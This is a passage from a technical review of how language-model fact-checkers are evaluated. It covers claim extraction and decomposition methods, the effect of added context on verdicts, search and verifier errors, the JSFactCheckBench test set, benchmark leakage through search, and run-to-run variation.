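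Metropolitansky and Larson tested their own method, Claimify, against three others on the answers in BingCheck, using GPT-4o for all four. The others were the extraction steps of SAFE and VeriScore, and DnD, a prompt from *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) that splits sentences and adds context in a single call.

Claimify processes an answer sentence by sentence. It first removes whatever can't be checked, such as advice, speculation and opinion. It then drops any ambiguous sentence if readers wouldn't agree on one interpretation, given the question and the surrounding text. It rewrites the other ambiguous sentences to make the agreed interpretation explicit. Finally, it splits the remaining sentences into claims, with brackets around any context it has inferred, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

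This caution causes some omissions. One list item in BingCheck is "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or designed the project, so Claimify discards the item. But a checker could verify the date under either reading, and discarding the item means a wrong date would go unnoticed. Claimify labels such sentences "Cannot be disambiguated", so a checker could at least show the user which ones Claimify skipped.

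For the sentence-level test, three people labelled all 6,490 sentences as containing a factual claim or not. One was an author of the paper, and the other two were colleagues who had not worked on Claimify. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 when they first practised and 0.72 in the main round, when two people labelled each sentence independently. It was 0.86 for the 82% of sentences on which both felt confident. The author settled the disagreements in the final round, which may favour Claimify because the author helped develop it.

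The other tests relied on GPT-4o as the judge. Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples of its work by hand and mostly agreed with it. For example, it contradicted them on 5 of 80 entailment judgements, while an older model built for this task contradicted them on 12 or 32, depending on the settings. The main results, in percent, were:

| Method | Claims that the answer implies | Checkable elements covered | Uncheckable elements kept out | Sentences classified correctly |
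|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 | 79.0 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 | 65.0 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 | 63.7 |

Claimify has the highest element-level F1, 92%, followed by DnD with 86%. But DnD passes the most checkable content to the verifier, and SAFE passes as much as Claimify. Claimify's advantage over both is that it filters out opinions and generalities, which the verifier would otherwise search for and often label "unsupported".

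VeriScore's claims are accurate, but they leave out 44% of the checkable elements. Some of these omissions are probably deliberate, because its developers wanted only claims that evidence could plausibly settle, and their definition may be stricter than the one in this test. The omissions still matter to anyone using VeriScore to find errors. If a verifier catches 80% of the false claims it sees, and false facts are as likely to be omitted as true ones, it would catch about 70% of an answer's errors with Claimify's claims and 45% with VeriScore's. The study didn't record which elements were false, so the assumption that true and false facts are equally likely to be omitted is untested. If chatbots tend to make mistakes in asides and minor details, and extraction steps tend to drop these, the real figures would be lower.

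DnD has the opposite weakness. About one in nine of its claims goes beyond what the answer says. In an example from *DNDSCORE*, DnD produced eight claims from a sentence saying that Liam Neeson gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his role in *Schindler's List*. These included that *Schindler's List* is a film and that "the mid-1990s" refers to the years around 1995. Such claims are nearly always true, so they raise an answer's factual precision without telling the reader anything.

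A program that extracted a claim from every sentence would have a sentence-level F1 of 77.3%, since 63% of the sentences contain a factual claim. DnD scores 77.5% and SAFE 78.2%, close to this baseline because they extract claims from nearly every sentence.

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested the step in which Factcheck-GPT selects factual statements. It kept 96% of the sentences that contained a factual claim, but also 44% of those that didn't. They left FacTool out of the comparison because it processes the whole answer at once and they wanted methods that work on single sentences.

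The element-level figures may somewhat overstate how well all four methods perform, because they cover only the 81% of sentences on which GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed about whether there was anything to check. The other 19% probably include many of the hardest cases.

### When missing context changes the verdict

People often disagree about whether a claim contains enough context, so Metropolitansky and Larson look at what happens when a checker uses the claim. In their example, an answer describes a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. An extraction step turns this into "John Smith supports government regulations". Although this claim names the person and reads well on its own, a search might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would then reject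 the claim even though the original sentence was right.

Sometimes a claim that looks incomplete can still be checked. The claim that "the court" helped to secure Bush's presidency by stopping the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but a search will find the US Supreme Court's decision in Bush v. Gore.

To test whether a claim is missing context, Metropolitansky and Larson have GPT-4o write a longer version with as much context as possible. They search separately for evidence on each version and check whether it supports that version. If only one version is supported, the missing context has usually changed the verdict. The exception is when the evidence found for the original claim also supports the longer version. They count this in the original's favour because it led to better evidence.

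The original and extracted versions of a claim can also both be supported, but for different reasons. An answer might call Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and extraction might shorten this to "Miller has been described as an architect". The system could then mark the claim as supported after finding a page about John Miller, who designs buildings. The verdict would be correct only by chance, and a user who followed the link would find a page about someone else.

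Here is how often each problem occurred with Google as the search engine:

| Method | Missing context changed the verdict | Same verdict, but the evidence did not support the full version | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 11.5% | 7.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 11.9% | 9.8% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 12.5% | 9.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 13.0% | 8.6% | 78.4% |

Claimify's lead over the other methods is small but statistically significant, except over VeriScore with Bing. More importantly, the verdict changed for about one claim in eight, whichever method extracted it. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with context, since two searches for the same claim can return different pages, and the verifier can give different verdicts on the same evidence. Running the identical claim twice would show how many verdicts change by chance, and only changes beyond that number should be attributed to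 extraction.

### The same text with different scores

Errors in splitting also affect the scores of the chatbots being checked. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate this with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was English and not a food critic, so a complete list of four claims gives a factual precision of 50%. A list with only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" gives 100%. A list that adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer" counts the checker's error against the chatbot.

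Wanner and colleagues took the biographies that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study, split them into claims in seven ways, and checked all the claims against Wikipedia with the same verifier. Averaged over the models, factual precision was between 33.0% and 35.3% for the six methods in which a language model split the sentences directly. It was 24.1% for the seventh, which first analysed the grammar of each sentence and then had a language model turn the fragments into full sentences. This method produced claims such as "Rights are civil", from a mention of civil rights.

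The number of claims had little effect on average factual precision, which was 33.0% both with a method that produced 20 claims per biography and with one that produced 43. The ranking of the models varied more. Alpaca 65B scored higher than InstructGPT with the 43-claim method (44.0% to 40.1%) but slightly lower with the 20-claim method (42.8% to 43.2%). GPT-4 fell from first place to third with the grammar-based method.

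Wanner and colleagues propose choosing a splitting method by its DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that the original sentence supports. Methods score well if they split sentences finely without inventing anything. Their own method scored highest, at 42.3, compared with 31.7 for the original FActScore prompt and 20.0 for the lowest-scoring method. It uses examples that they split by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements consist of simple ones about a single property or relation.

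But a method can also raise its DecompScore by repeating itself, since every supported claim counts. When the later *DNDSCORE* study filtered out this method's repeated and uninformative claims, only 24 of about 43 per biography remained. A high DecompScore is therefore weak evidence of good coverage. The advice to discard any claim that the original sentence doesn't support is more useful, because following it keeps invented claims from affecting the chatbot's score.

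### Thirteen points from added context

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze used the same biographies to study what happens when a checker adds context to small claims. The verifier often rejected true claims that contained a pronoun and little other context. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite each claim to stand alone, and ran the same verifier again. They also tested a method they call DnDScore, which shows the verifier both versions and instructs it to judge the small claim, using the longer one only as context.

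| What the verifier judged | Claims per biography | Judged supported |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims alone | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| The same claims, rewritten with context | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| The same small claims, with the rewritten ones as context | 43.5 | 46.4% |
| Claims from sentences rewritten before splitting, with those sentences as context | 45.5 | 61.5% |

Adding context to the same claims raised measured factual precision by almost 13 points. GPT-4's biographies scored only about three points higher than ChatGPT's when this method split both without adding context. A developer who added context to one model's claims but not the other's could therefore rank the worse model higher.

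In a related comparison, adding context to claims from the DnD prompt changed 16% of verdicts from unsupported to supported and 3% the other way. In almost half of the changes to "supported", the rewriting had replaced a pronoun. Context can also expose an error. The verifier accepted a claim that Matthew Perry was a lead actor in "the sitcom", but rejected it once the claim named the show described in the biography, *The Matt Payne Show*.

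Rewriting a claim can introduce new errors. The claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera had begun his wrestling career was true, but the rewritten version gave him another wrestler's real name, and the verifier rejected it. With DnDScore, the verifier accepted the original claim despite the wrong name in the context. It could also overlook wrong context when the chatbot made the error, unless another claim on the list covers that error.

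The table can't show which score is closest to the truth without human verdicts on the same claims. Repetition probably explains part of the 61.5%. If every sentence about Quentin Tarantino is first rewritten to call him "the American filmmaker Quentin Tarantino", splitting those sentences repeatedly produces the claim that he is an American filmmaker. The verifier was also a small model based on LLaMA 7B. A stronger one might gain less from added context because it could work out who "he" is from the subject's name in the prompt. Added context could help more in a web search, where a query without a name may retrieve pages about the wrong person, whereas these tests supplied the right Wikipedia article.

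### How small a claim should be

The main argument for splitting answers into small claims is that it shows where an error is. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested this without a web search. They had five language models answer each question repeatedly and treated agreement between the answers as a sign that a statement was correct. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On biographies, the best methods reached 0.73 to 0.80 for single claims and 0.65 to 0.72 for whole sentences. AUROC was also higher for claims than for sentences in answers about science and geography, for all five models.

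Scoring claims and scoring sentences aren't quite the same task. A sentence counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong, so 72% of one model's claims about people were correct but only 46% of its sentences were. A stricter test would combine the claim scores into a score for each sentence and compare both methods on the same sentences. Working with claims still has a practical advantage, because a program can delete one claim and keep the rest of the sentence. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of this model's claims with lower confidence scores, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

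They also found that claims can be too small. Some of their methods turn a claim into a question and check whether the model answers it consistently. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but "comedian" and "writer" are equally correct answers. The full sentence listed all her professions and would have led to a question with one complete answer. These methods usually did better with sentences than with claims. FacTool also turns claims into questions for its searches, so it could have the same problem, though a search engine may return a page that lists all her professions.

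Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It contains two claims, one about each state, but a program could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". They left the size of claims out of their tests, both for this reason and because earlier studies had found that smaller claims don't consistently make fact-checking more accurate.

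### Training a model to split

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to split text into claims of a suitable size. They first trained it on about 13,700 examples written by a much larger Llama model. They then trained it by trial and error, rewarding correct formatting, claims that met a checklist of qualities, and claims that led the verifier to the right verdict.

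The comparison of splitting methods used six test sets. Four contained sentences or short passages from biographies, checked against Wikipedia. The other two contained whole answers from FELM and BingCheck, checked with Google.

| Splitting method | Average number of claims | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, an earlier trained method | 1.7 | 0.659 |
| Trained model | 8.1 | 0.718 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 0.698 |
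| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 0.655 |

The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims did worst, but the table isolates the effect of claim size less cleanly than it appears to. DyDecomp used a different verifier, and the results for the two prompts on FELM and BingCheck came from an earlier study with a similar setup.

The scoring rule also penalises splitting sentences into many claims, because on the biographies a sentence counted as supported only if the verifier accepted every claim from it. For single sentences from PerplexityAI, the FActScore prompt produced 10.8 claims on average and the trained model 2.4. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of true claims at random, an entirely true sentence would pass about 58% of the time with 10.8 claims and 89% of the time with 2.4. Scoring each claim separately would avoid this effect.

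The trained model's lead comes from its results on the biographies. On the two sets checked with Google, other methods had a higher macro-F1, and the trained model's balanced accuracy was about 56% on both, where guessing would give 50%. DyDecomp had the highest macro-F1 on BingCheck, 0.68, but it recognised only 8% of the unsupported answers, while the trained model recognised 50%. So these results do not show that better splitting makes a web-search checker reliable on whole answers.

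Magomere and colleagues also examined the claims directly. Three of them judged the claims from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. All three agreed on 74% to 93% of judgements, depending on the quality they were assessing. The FActScore prompt covered the sentences about as completely as the trained model did, but its claims overlapped heavily and included trivial ones, such as that 12 February 2025 is a date. Its low macro-F1 therefore doesn't mean that it misses facts, and a developer who cares mainly about omissions might still prefer it and remove the duplicates afterwards.

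Training only for correct verdicts was risky. Without the checklist and the initial examples, Magomere and colleagues' model learned to produce fewer, broader claims. On single sentences from PerplexityAI, the average number of claims fell from 2.0 to 1.5 and macro-F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.73. On FELM, which was not used in training, macro-F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.65. The full training method also depended somewhat on its verifier. With a different verifier, the trained model still beat an untrained Llama 8B on five of the six sets, but its macro-F1 on BingCheck dropped from 0.59 to 0.19.

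## Testing search and verdicts: sources, dates and surrounding text

Once a claim has been listed for checking, a checker can still go wrong in two ways. The search may miss the evidence that would settle the claim, or the verifier may misread it. Both errors produce the same wrong verdict, but the first calls for a better search and the second for a better verifier.

### Changing only the evidence

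To tell the two apart, researchers can keep the claims and the verifier the same and make the evidence harder to use, one step at a time. For the claim that Thomas Bouch was a designer of the Forth Bridge, the steps would be:

1. Give the verifier only the deciding passage, a sentence that names Fowler and Baker as the designers.
2. Give it the whole encyclopedia article that contains this sentence.
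3. Give it several pages, including the article and the page on Bouch's abandoned plan.
4. Let the checker run its own live search.

If the verifier gets the claim wrong at step 1, either it misread the evidence or the gold label is wrong. A drop in accuracy at step 2 means it has trouble finding the right sentence in a long text, and a drop at step 3 means it has trouble choosing between sources. Any further drop at step 4 is due to the search. The test also needs a run with no evidence, because a verifier that learned the answer in training will do well at step 4 even if the search returns nothing useful.

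### What the search found for Factcheck-Bench

The annotators of Factcheck-Bench could settle 439 of the 661 claims using the five passages that the program had retrieved for each. They searched by hand for the other 222 and still could not settle 21 of them. Almost half of the false claims needed a search by hand, but only about a quarter of the true ones did. Wang and colleagues suggest that automatic search works poorly for claims involving rare knowledge or false premises. For example, few pages list people who didn't design a bridge, while a page that names its designers is easy to find.

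An average over all claims therefore makes a search meant to catch errors look better than it is. Factcheck-GPT still caught 80% of the false claims in this set. That rate alone can't show whether its own search found better pages, GPT-4 already knew the answers, or the system rejected claims just because it found no support for them.

More than half of the retrieved passages were irrelevant to their claims, so a verifier has to recognise these before it can weigh the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this stance detection on the 3,305 pairs of claims and passages, first with all four labels and then with full and partial support merged into one:

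| Model | Accuracy, four labels | Macro-F1, four labels | Accuracy, three labels | Macro-F1, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 26% | 0.22 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 20% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT | 37% | 0.33 | 57% | 0.48 |
| RoBERTa | – | – | 61% | 0.51 |

RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained to tell whether one text follows from another, did best, but a program that called every passage irrelevant would also have been right more than half the time. Results were worst for "refute", the label that matters most for finding errors. ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 both had an F1 of about 0.1 on it, so a checker that relied on their stance labels would have missed most contradictions.

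Contradiction was also the hardest class for a newer model. For *LLMPEDIA*, an annotator reviewed 99 verdicts that GPT-4.1-nano had based on Wikipedia articles, 33 of each kind. The annotator judged only 24 of the 99 claims to be refuted, so at least nine of the model's 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong.

### Wikipedia or the whole web

Wang and colleagues also ran two verifiers on Factcheck-Bench twice, once with passages from Wikipedia and once with web pages from Google. Since each verifier stayed the same, the difference between its two results is due to the evidence.

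| Verifier | Evidence | False claims caught | True claims rejected | False-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Wikipedia | 56% | 26% | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Web | 56% | 20% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 60% | 33% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | Web | 62% | 26% | 0.46 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the better results with web pages to Wikipedia's limited coverage. The separate rates show that the wider search reduced false alarms by six or seven points but caught hardly any more errors. This pattern is expected from verifiers that treat missing support as a sign of error, because they reject true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention but accept them when a web page confirms them.

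How a checker searches a source also affects how many claims it can't settle. *LLMPEDIA* reports that for subjects with a Wikipedia article, 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable. The checker used only the subject's own article as evidence, so a claim confirmed only by another Wikipedia article counted as unverifiable. For subjects without an article, the checker searched 133 approved web domains for the subject's name and used at most three pages. When it found usable pages, 57.6% of claims were supported. The two support rates cover different subjects, and those without a Wikipedia article are generally more obscure, so the lower rate doesn't show that the web is a worse source.

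### Checking from memory alone

Xie and colleagues ran FIRE with its search tool switched off, which tests how much checking a set of claims depends on search. The numbers of false claims caught can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Backbone | Test set | False-class F1 with search | False-class F1 without | False claims caught with search | False claims caught without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
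| GPT-4o | FacTool-QA | 0.68 | 0.57 | 40 of 56 | 30 of 56 |
| GPT-4o | FELM-WK | 0.63 | 0.65 | 46 of 85 | 47 of 85 |
| GPT-4o | BingCheck | 0.68 | 0.71 | 28 of 42 | 27 of 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FacTool-QA | 0.59 | 0.49 | 33 of 56 | 27 of 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FELM-WK | 0.53 | 0.48 | 37 of 85 | 31 of 85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BingCheck | 0.70 | 0.63 | 28 of 42 | 24 of 42 |

With GPT-4o, searching helped FIRE catch ten more false claims on FacTool-QA but made no real difference on FELM-WK or BingCheck. SAFE, which searches for every claim, also does no better than GPT-4o's memory on those two sets, though its false-class F1 on FacTool-QA is 0.71, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o from memory. FIRE often doesn't search even when it can, but SAFE's results suggest that this may not be the reason searching didn't help it on FELM-WK and BingCheck.

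With GPT-4o-mini, search helps a little on all three sets, because the smaller model stores fewer facts. Whether a set tests search therefore depends on the backbone model, and a set that tested it in 2024 may no longer do so with a 2026 model. Anyone who publishes a comparison can add one run without search for each backbone to show readers how much room search had to improve the results.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

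In the review described earlier, Xie and colleagues attributed 30 of FIRE's 135 mistakes to missing or inaccurate evidence and 16 to wrong knowledge in the model's memory. They also found eight cases of excessive strictness, such as rejecting a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the evidence called it the "Word-Cross Puzzle". Sorting mistakes this way takes judgement, and it can't show whether better evidence would have prevented a mistake.

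Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, checked 293 claims twice with the same verifier, a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The claims come from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, not from chatbot answers. In the first run, the program searched small collections that held only the evidence human annotators had chosen. In the second, it searched all of Wikipedia (5.4 million pages) for the FEVER claims and about 73,000 archived web documents for the AVeriTeC claims. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

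Because Pavlíček and colleagues saved everything the verifier read, they could trace where the annotators' evidence had gone missing. The table covers the errors on claims for which such evidence exists:

| What happened to the annotators' evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
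| The program dropped it before the verifier read it | 2 | 3 |
| It reached the verifier, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The program failed to finish | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, nearly all the errors arose after the search had found the right evidence, while most errors with the full collections occurred when evidence was missing. The last column is less exact than the first because, for AVeriTeC, Pavlíček and colleagues could only check whether the right page had reached the verifier, which might have received the wrong part of it. The checker was still right on 38% of the 60 AVeriTeC claims with a cited page missing from the collection, perhaps because other pages provided enough evidence.

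The drop on the Wikipedia claims has a different cause. The checker did about as well as before on claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, but on the 65 claims labelled "not enough evidence", its correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. The small collections had no pages on the subject of many of these claims, which made it easy to abstain. The full Wikipedia had plenty of related text, and the verifier answered true or false for 48 of the 65. Nobody checked whether any of these verdicts were justified. If most were not, a live search would make the problem worse, since the web has something related to almost any claim.

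More elaborate searching didn't recover the losses. Pavlíček and colleagues tried letting the model search again when the evidence looked thin, having it plan its questions in advance, and giving it a free choice of search tools. Free choice of tools took 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one. It scored higher on FEVER and AVeriTeC and lower on FEVER 2.0, by margins too small to mean much. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search (95% confidence interval −5.2 to +2.1). But the model was small, and a stronger one might plan its searches better.

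The trace also exposed errors that arose after the verifier had reached its verdict. The program replaced verdicts that broke certain rules with "not enough evidence". One rule required extra proof for claims that report what somebody said, which the program identified by words such as "declared". The program mistook "states" for a verb in a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", so it applied the rule there too. On AVeriTeC, these rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 with the small collections. Without the earlier verdicts, the verifier would have looked overcautious. A checker's developer can find such faults by saving the verdict before and after applying the rules.

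### JSFactCheckBench: approved sources and a stated date

The claims in that study are ready-made, and most of those in FEVER were written for the purpose. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, ran a similar test on claims from chatbot answers. Their test set, JSFactCheckBench, which appeared in October 2026, has 1,913 claims in Japanese. The claims come from 170 answers that eleven models gave to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. One question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free.

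Niwa and colleagues decided in advance which websites could count as evidence. They approved Japanese government, university and registered company domains, the websites of newspaper publishers' association members and companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. They left out blogs and two fact-checking sites. For each claim, a program searched Google and kept up to ten pages from approved sites. Three professional annotators then judged the claim from these pages.

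An approved list keeps out anonymous posts, like the Reddit thread about Neptune that turned up for Factcheck-Bench, but it can't rank the sources that remain. About a quarter of the pages the annotators based their verdicts on were on Japanese company domains. A company is a good source for its product's price but a poor one for whether the product works. Niwa and colleagues also excluded PDF files, the format of many official documents, because reading them would have taken too long.

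The annotators judged 929 claims supported and 250 refuted, and could not settle 559. They considered the remaining 175 impossible to evaluate, for example because they were opinions. If only one of the three annotators found deciding evidence, that annotator's label was used. This makes sense when the others overlooked something, but it also lets one person's misreading set the label. Two more people relabelled 50 claims, and 94% of the labels agreed. But they were shown the passage that the first annotators had relied on, so this checked how the evidence was read, not how well it was searched for.

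The work took 294 hours and cost about $7.50 per claim. Only 250 claims were false, so each false claim cost nearly $60. Measuring hit rates precisely therefore requires paying for many true claims as well.

Each label holds for a stated date, normally the day the evidence was collected. The truth of some claims depends on that date. ChatGPT's statement about Argentina and the World Cup, for example, was correct until December 2022. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 39 of their 85 questions could change over time, such as whether a certain headset has an app for Formula 1. The models that wrote the answers came out in 2023 and 2024, but the labels in the examples Niwa and colleagues give are dated February 2026, so a "refuted" claim may have been true when the model was trained.

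Giving the verifier the date raised some scores and lowered others. Macro-F1 changed by up to 0.06, and the changes were significant for three of the six models tested. Including the date is still the fairer way to run a test, because a verifier without it can't determine which of two conflicting pages is out of date relative to the label.

### From one passage to ten pages

Niwa and colleagues tested six models on the same claims, from memory and with the evidence at each of the first three steps above. Four are open Japanese models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The scores are macro-F1 over three verdicts. In the last column, the models were also given the date, the question and the full answer the claim came from.

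| Model | From memory | Deciding passage | Page with the passage | Up to ten pages | Deciding passage and the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 | 0.352 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
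| Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.750 |

The gap between the best and worst models was 0.08 when they received the deciding passage and 0.25 when they had to pick the right source from up to ten pages. Niwa and colleagues conclude that a test with only the deciding passage would not measure the ability that separates these models. The evidence that the gap widens is convincing, but much of the increase comes from Llama-3.1-Swallow. Without that model, the gap grows only from 0.08 to 0.12. With all six models included and the date stated in the prompt, it grows from 0.11 to 0.19.

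GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost some accuracy when they had to find the passage within a page, and almost none when they had to choose between pages. For these two models, finding the passage is harder than choosing the page, at least when the right page is among the options. It always was in this test, because Niwa and colleagues cut each page to 600 characters and made sure that the excerpt from the cited page included the deciding passage. A live search may not return the right page, and its snippets may cut off the sentence that matters.

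The fourth step is missing here, but the AVeriTeC test described in the first section gives an idea of how large its effect is. In that test, replacing the annotators' evidence with a single round of search lowered one model's score by almost 50 points, far more than the strong models lose when they are given ten pages instead of a passage.

### Showing the verifier the whole answer

When the four open models saw the complete answer as well as the deciding passage, their macro-F1 roughly halved, and all four scored lower than they had from memory on the claim alone. The scores fell because the models chose "supported" more often. LLM-jp-4 gave this verdict for 54% of claims when it saw only the passage and the claim, and for 93% when it also saw the question and the answer. The complete answer can help a verifier work out what a word like "it" refers to, and the prompt had told LLM-jp-4 to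 use the answer only for that purpose. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the models treated the answer as evidence for its own claims.

For a fact-checker this is close to the worst possible failure, since the answer is the text it is supposed to check. The failure also makes a chatbot look better in a report, because it raises factual precision. The commercial models were less affected. Sonnet 5's score hardly changed when it had the deciding passage, while GPT-5.1's fell by 0.06 compared with its score when it had the passage and the date.

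The claims in this test had already been decontextualised, so the full answer could add little useful context. That is a reason to add the missing context to each claim during extraction and not show the rest of the answer to a small verifier. A developer who prefers to show the answer can check for the drift by comparing the share of "supported" verdicts with and without the answer.

### Errors in the part the user asked about

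In an answer about ambulances, a mistake about whether they are free is more harmful than a mistake about the number to call for a fire engine. Niwa and colleagues had annotators label each claim by its role in the answer. A quarter of the claims answered the question directly, about two-thirds added related information, and the rest were irrelevant.

All six models were less accurate on the direct answers to users' questions than on the related information. With the full page as evidence, the difference ranged from 4 to 12 percentage points and was statistically significant for three of the models. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy over all claims, 74.6%, but on the direct answers it was less accurate than GPT-5.1, at 67.0% against 70.7%.

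The two groups have almost the same proportions of true, false and unsettled claims, so an imbalance in the labels doesn't explain the difference. The source of the questions might explain it. They come from misleading information, so the direct answers deal with the disputed point, while the related information is often ordinary background. The difference could be smaller for everyday questions.

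Importance labels help only if they distinguish more important claims from less important ones. Wang and colleagues also rated importance in Factcheck-Bench, but their annotators put 419 of the 678 claims in the top category and only 32 in the bottom one. Niwa and colleagues used a more practical criterion, asking whether the claim could answer the question by itself.

### Pages that already contain the verdict

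Niwa and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites because a checker that finds a published verdict can copy it. This is fine for a user, since a careful professional fact check may be the best evidence available, but it makes a test a poor measure of how the checker handles new claims that nobody has checked. Factcheck-Bench has this problem because some of its examples came from published reports of ChatGPT errors. A live search today may find those reports, or the test set itself with its labels.

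Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens with medical exam questions. They distinguish three degrees of leakage:

- The search returns an address that belongs to the test set or to a site hosting exam questions.
- A page contains the question or the text it was based on, but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and the correct answer.

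Wang, Zhang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent that leaves a full record of its searches. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, it found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 84% of questions right when it had found only suspicious web addresses, and 98% when it had also found the answer but not the question on a separate page. If the questions were otherwise equally hard, leaks on this scale would raise the overall score by roughly three percentage points. The largest inflation they report is 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

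Exam questions spread more widely on the web than labelled claims do, so these rates may not carry over to fact-checking. But a difference of a few points can change the ranking of two similar checkers, and the one with the better search will find more leaks. Blocking the sites that host the test set removes some leaks but misses copies on forums and study sites. Saving the address and text of every page a checker retrieves lets others look for leaks later and rescore the checker without the affected claims. Private test sets avoid the problem as long as they stay unpublished.

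### Search results that change between runs

Live search results also change, so the same checker can give a different verdict on the same claim the next day. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written search answers on Reddit, reports that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, even when the answers were similar. The sources varied most for small communities. A checker's verdicts may therefore vary most on obscure subjects, where it also has the least evidence.

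An agent's own choices add to the variation. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, reports running GPT-4.1 with a search tool twice on 300 questions that require several facts. The final answers differed for 29% of the questions. When GPT-4.1 graded the same outputs twice, the average score changed by only 1.3 points. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that more of the instability came from producing the answers than from grading them.

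A verifier may change its verdicts even when the evidence is frozen. Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model the same 293 requests twice, with identical claims and passages and with randomness switched off. The model changed its verdict on 20 of them. Accuracy changed by only one claim on each of the three test sets because the changes nearly cancelled out. In a repeat with the full collections, 32 verdicts changed, and accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6%. They suspect the cause is the way the server reuses earlier computations but didn't confirm it.

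A checker's average score can stay stable across runs even when many individual verdicts change. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks on live websites, reports a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points over three runs. Such a small variation is reassuring when comparing average scores on a large test, but an editor also needs to know whether a warning about one claim would still appear tomorrow. Researchers could address both needs by running each checker several times and reporting the share of verdicts that changed alongside the average score.

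### Freezing the evidence

Researchers can reduce the variation by running all the checkers within a short period, so that they search nearly the same web. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends this, along with saving and publishing the raw search responses so that others can replay them. A replay is ideal for comparing verifiers, because every verifier reads the same evidence. It is of little use for testing a new search method, since the saved responses cover only the queries that earlier checkers sent, and even a better query would return nothing.

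A fixed collection of documents with its own search engine allows new queries, and Pavlíček and colleagues used the archived pages that come with AVeriTeC in this way. But only 39 of the 99 claims that cite a web page had all their cited pages in the archive, so a checker can lose points for failing to find a page that isn't there. Because of copyright, Niwa and colleagues publish the addresses of their pages and the passages that the annotators quoted, but not the full text. Anyone repeating the test with whole pages must download them again, and the pages may have changed.

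## Published head-to-head comparisons and why their numbers disagree

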